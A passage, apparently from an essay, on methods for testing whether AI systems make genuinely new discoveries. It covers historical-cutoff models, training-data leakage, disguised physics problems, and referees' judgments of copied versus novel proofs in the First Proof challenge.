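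So far researchers have mostly built such models and checked whether their knowledge stops at the cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913. Its developers tested it and similar models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how improbable each model rated a description of each event. For models with a historical cutoff, this figure starts to rise shortly before the cutoff and stays higher afterwards. They also tested whether the models could answer a question about each event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data.

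A model trained on text up to 1913 would be unsuitable for testing whether AI can invent general relativity, even if no later text had leaked into its training data. By then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and come close to the final theory, so a model trained on his papers would only have to finish his work. To test whether a model can make the jump itself, the data has to stop before his 1907 review. With so little text to learn from, the model may fail because it is weak at physics in general, so a failure would mean little. A success would be impressive only if no later text had leaked.

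Leaks of later text into a model's training data are hard to rule out. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, and a probe meant to show how much of the record of a given year a model has read. The probe gives a ratio that stays between 0.99 and 1.01 for modern models with no cutoff and rises for models of older text. One version of Lüshi scored 1.09, but so did a small model whose training collection contained the work used as the test, so the probe can't confirm that a cutoff has held. Texts about an earlier period can also contain later knowledge. The annals used to test the years after 1644 come from a history compiled between 1914 and 1927, so a passage about the seventeenth century may have been written in the twentieth. Scientific texts have the same problem when a later editor adds a preface or a note.

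A seemingly simpler test is to disguise the physics shown to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an attempt with a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from history, such as dark energy versus grey dust as the reason distant exploding stars look faint, and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the episodes were named, but in only 48%, about chance, when the researchers renamed every quantity.

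The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100% even when the theory was disguised. The researchers attribute this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognizable whatever letters are used. This makes relativity, the theory people most want to use for the test, the hardest to disguise. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead questions models about worlds with altered physics, where a memorized law may give the wrong answer.

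The wording of the question can also help the model. Asking a model trained only on text up to 1906 to make gravity consistent with special relativity already chooses the problem for it, and asking what a falling person feels gives away most of the answer. A fair test would have to count both as hints in Gowers's sense.

### Ratings of novelty and close copies

Ratings by specialists are the most direct way to judge whether a connection is new, and the First Proof referees' reports show the value and limits of this method. Problem 2 in the June batch is the clearest example of copying. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved a 1977 conjecture about how short and wide a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. For First Proof he restated the problem in terms of triangles that may stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He recorded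 that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

Three systems solved it, and all three translated his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. UCLA's harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT cited him only as background for the other half of the problem. The referees passed all three because the mathematics was correct, but they wrote that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper immediately.

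Yet the second half of ProofCouncil's solution contains a construction from six triangles that surprised the same referees. One solution can include both a close copy and something new, and a single rating for the whole proof would hide this. Translating the first half was not trivial either. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years.

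In that case the copied labels revealed the source, but Problem 1 was harder to judge. Referees noticed that two of the solutions used ideas close to those of the logician Dan Turetsky without mentioning him. They thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had drawn on his work, partly because the title of one of his papers shares keywords with the problem, but they couldn't be sure.

Computers can find copied wording. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' responses to ordinary requests with text already online. Asked for an encyclopedia article about black holes, Claude 3 Opus reproduced a 1,170-character passage. But such a search would have missed Kolda's case, where the model had restated someone else's idea in its own words. She found the source because she knew the technical terms another author would have used.

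Another weakness of the ratings is that the referees knew every solution came from a machine, though not which system had written it. That may have made them quicker to suspect borrowing, or easier to impress. First Proof already has human solutions, so it could check for this by editing all the solutions into a similar style and mixing the human ones in.

Referees can establish that a solution is correct and, as far as they know from their reading, that the connection it makes is new, but they can't establish within a few days that a concept is new and useful. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the proofs in OpenAI's October release for such concepts. The proofs it covers include one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and one that gives a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, a famous statement about colouring networks.
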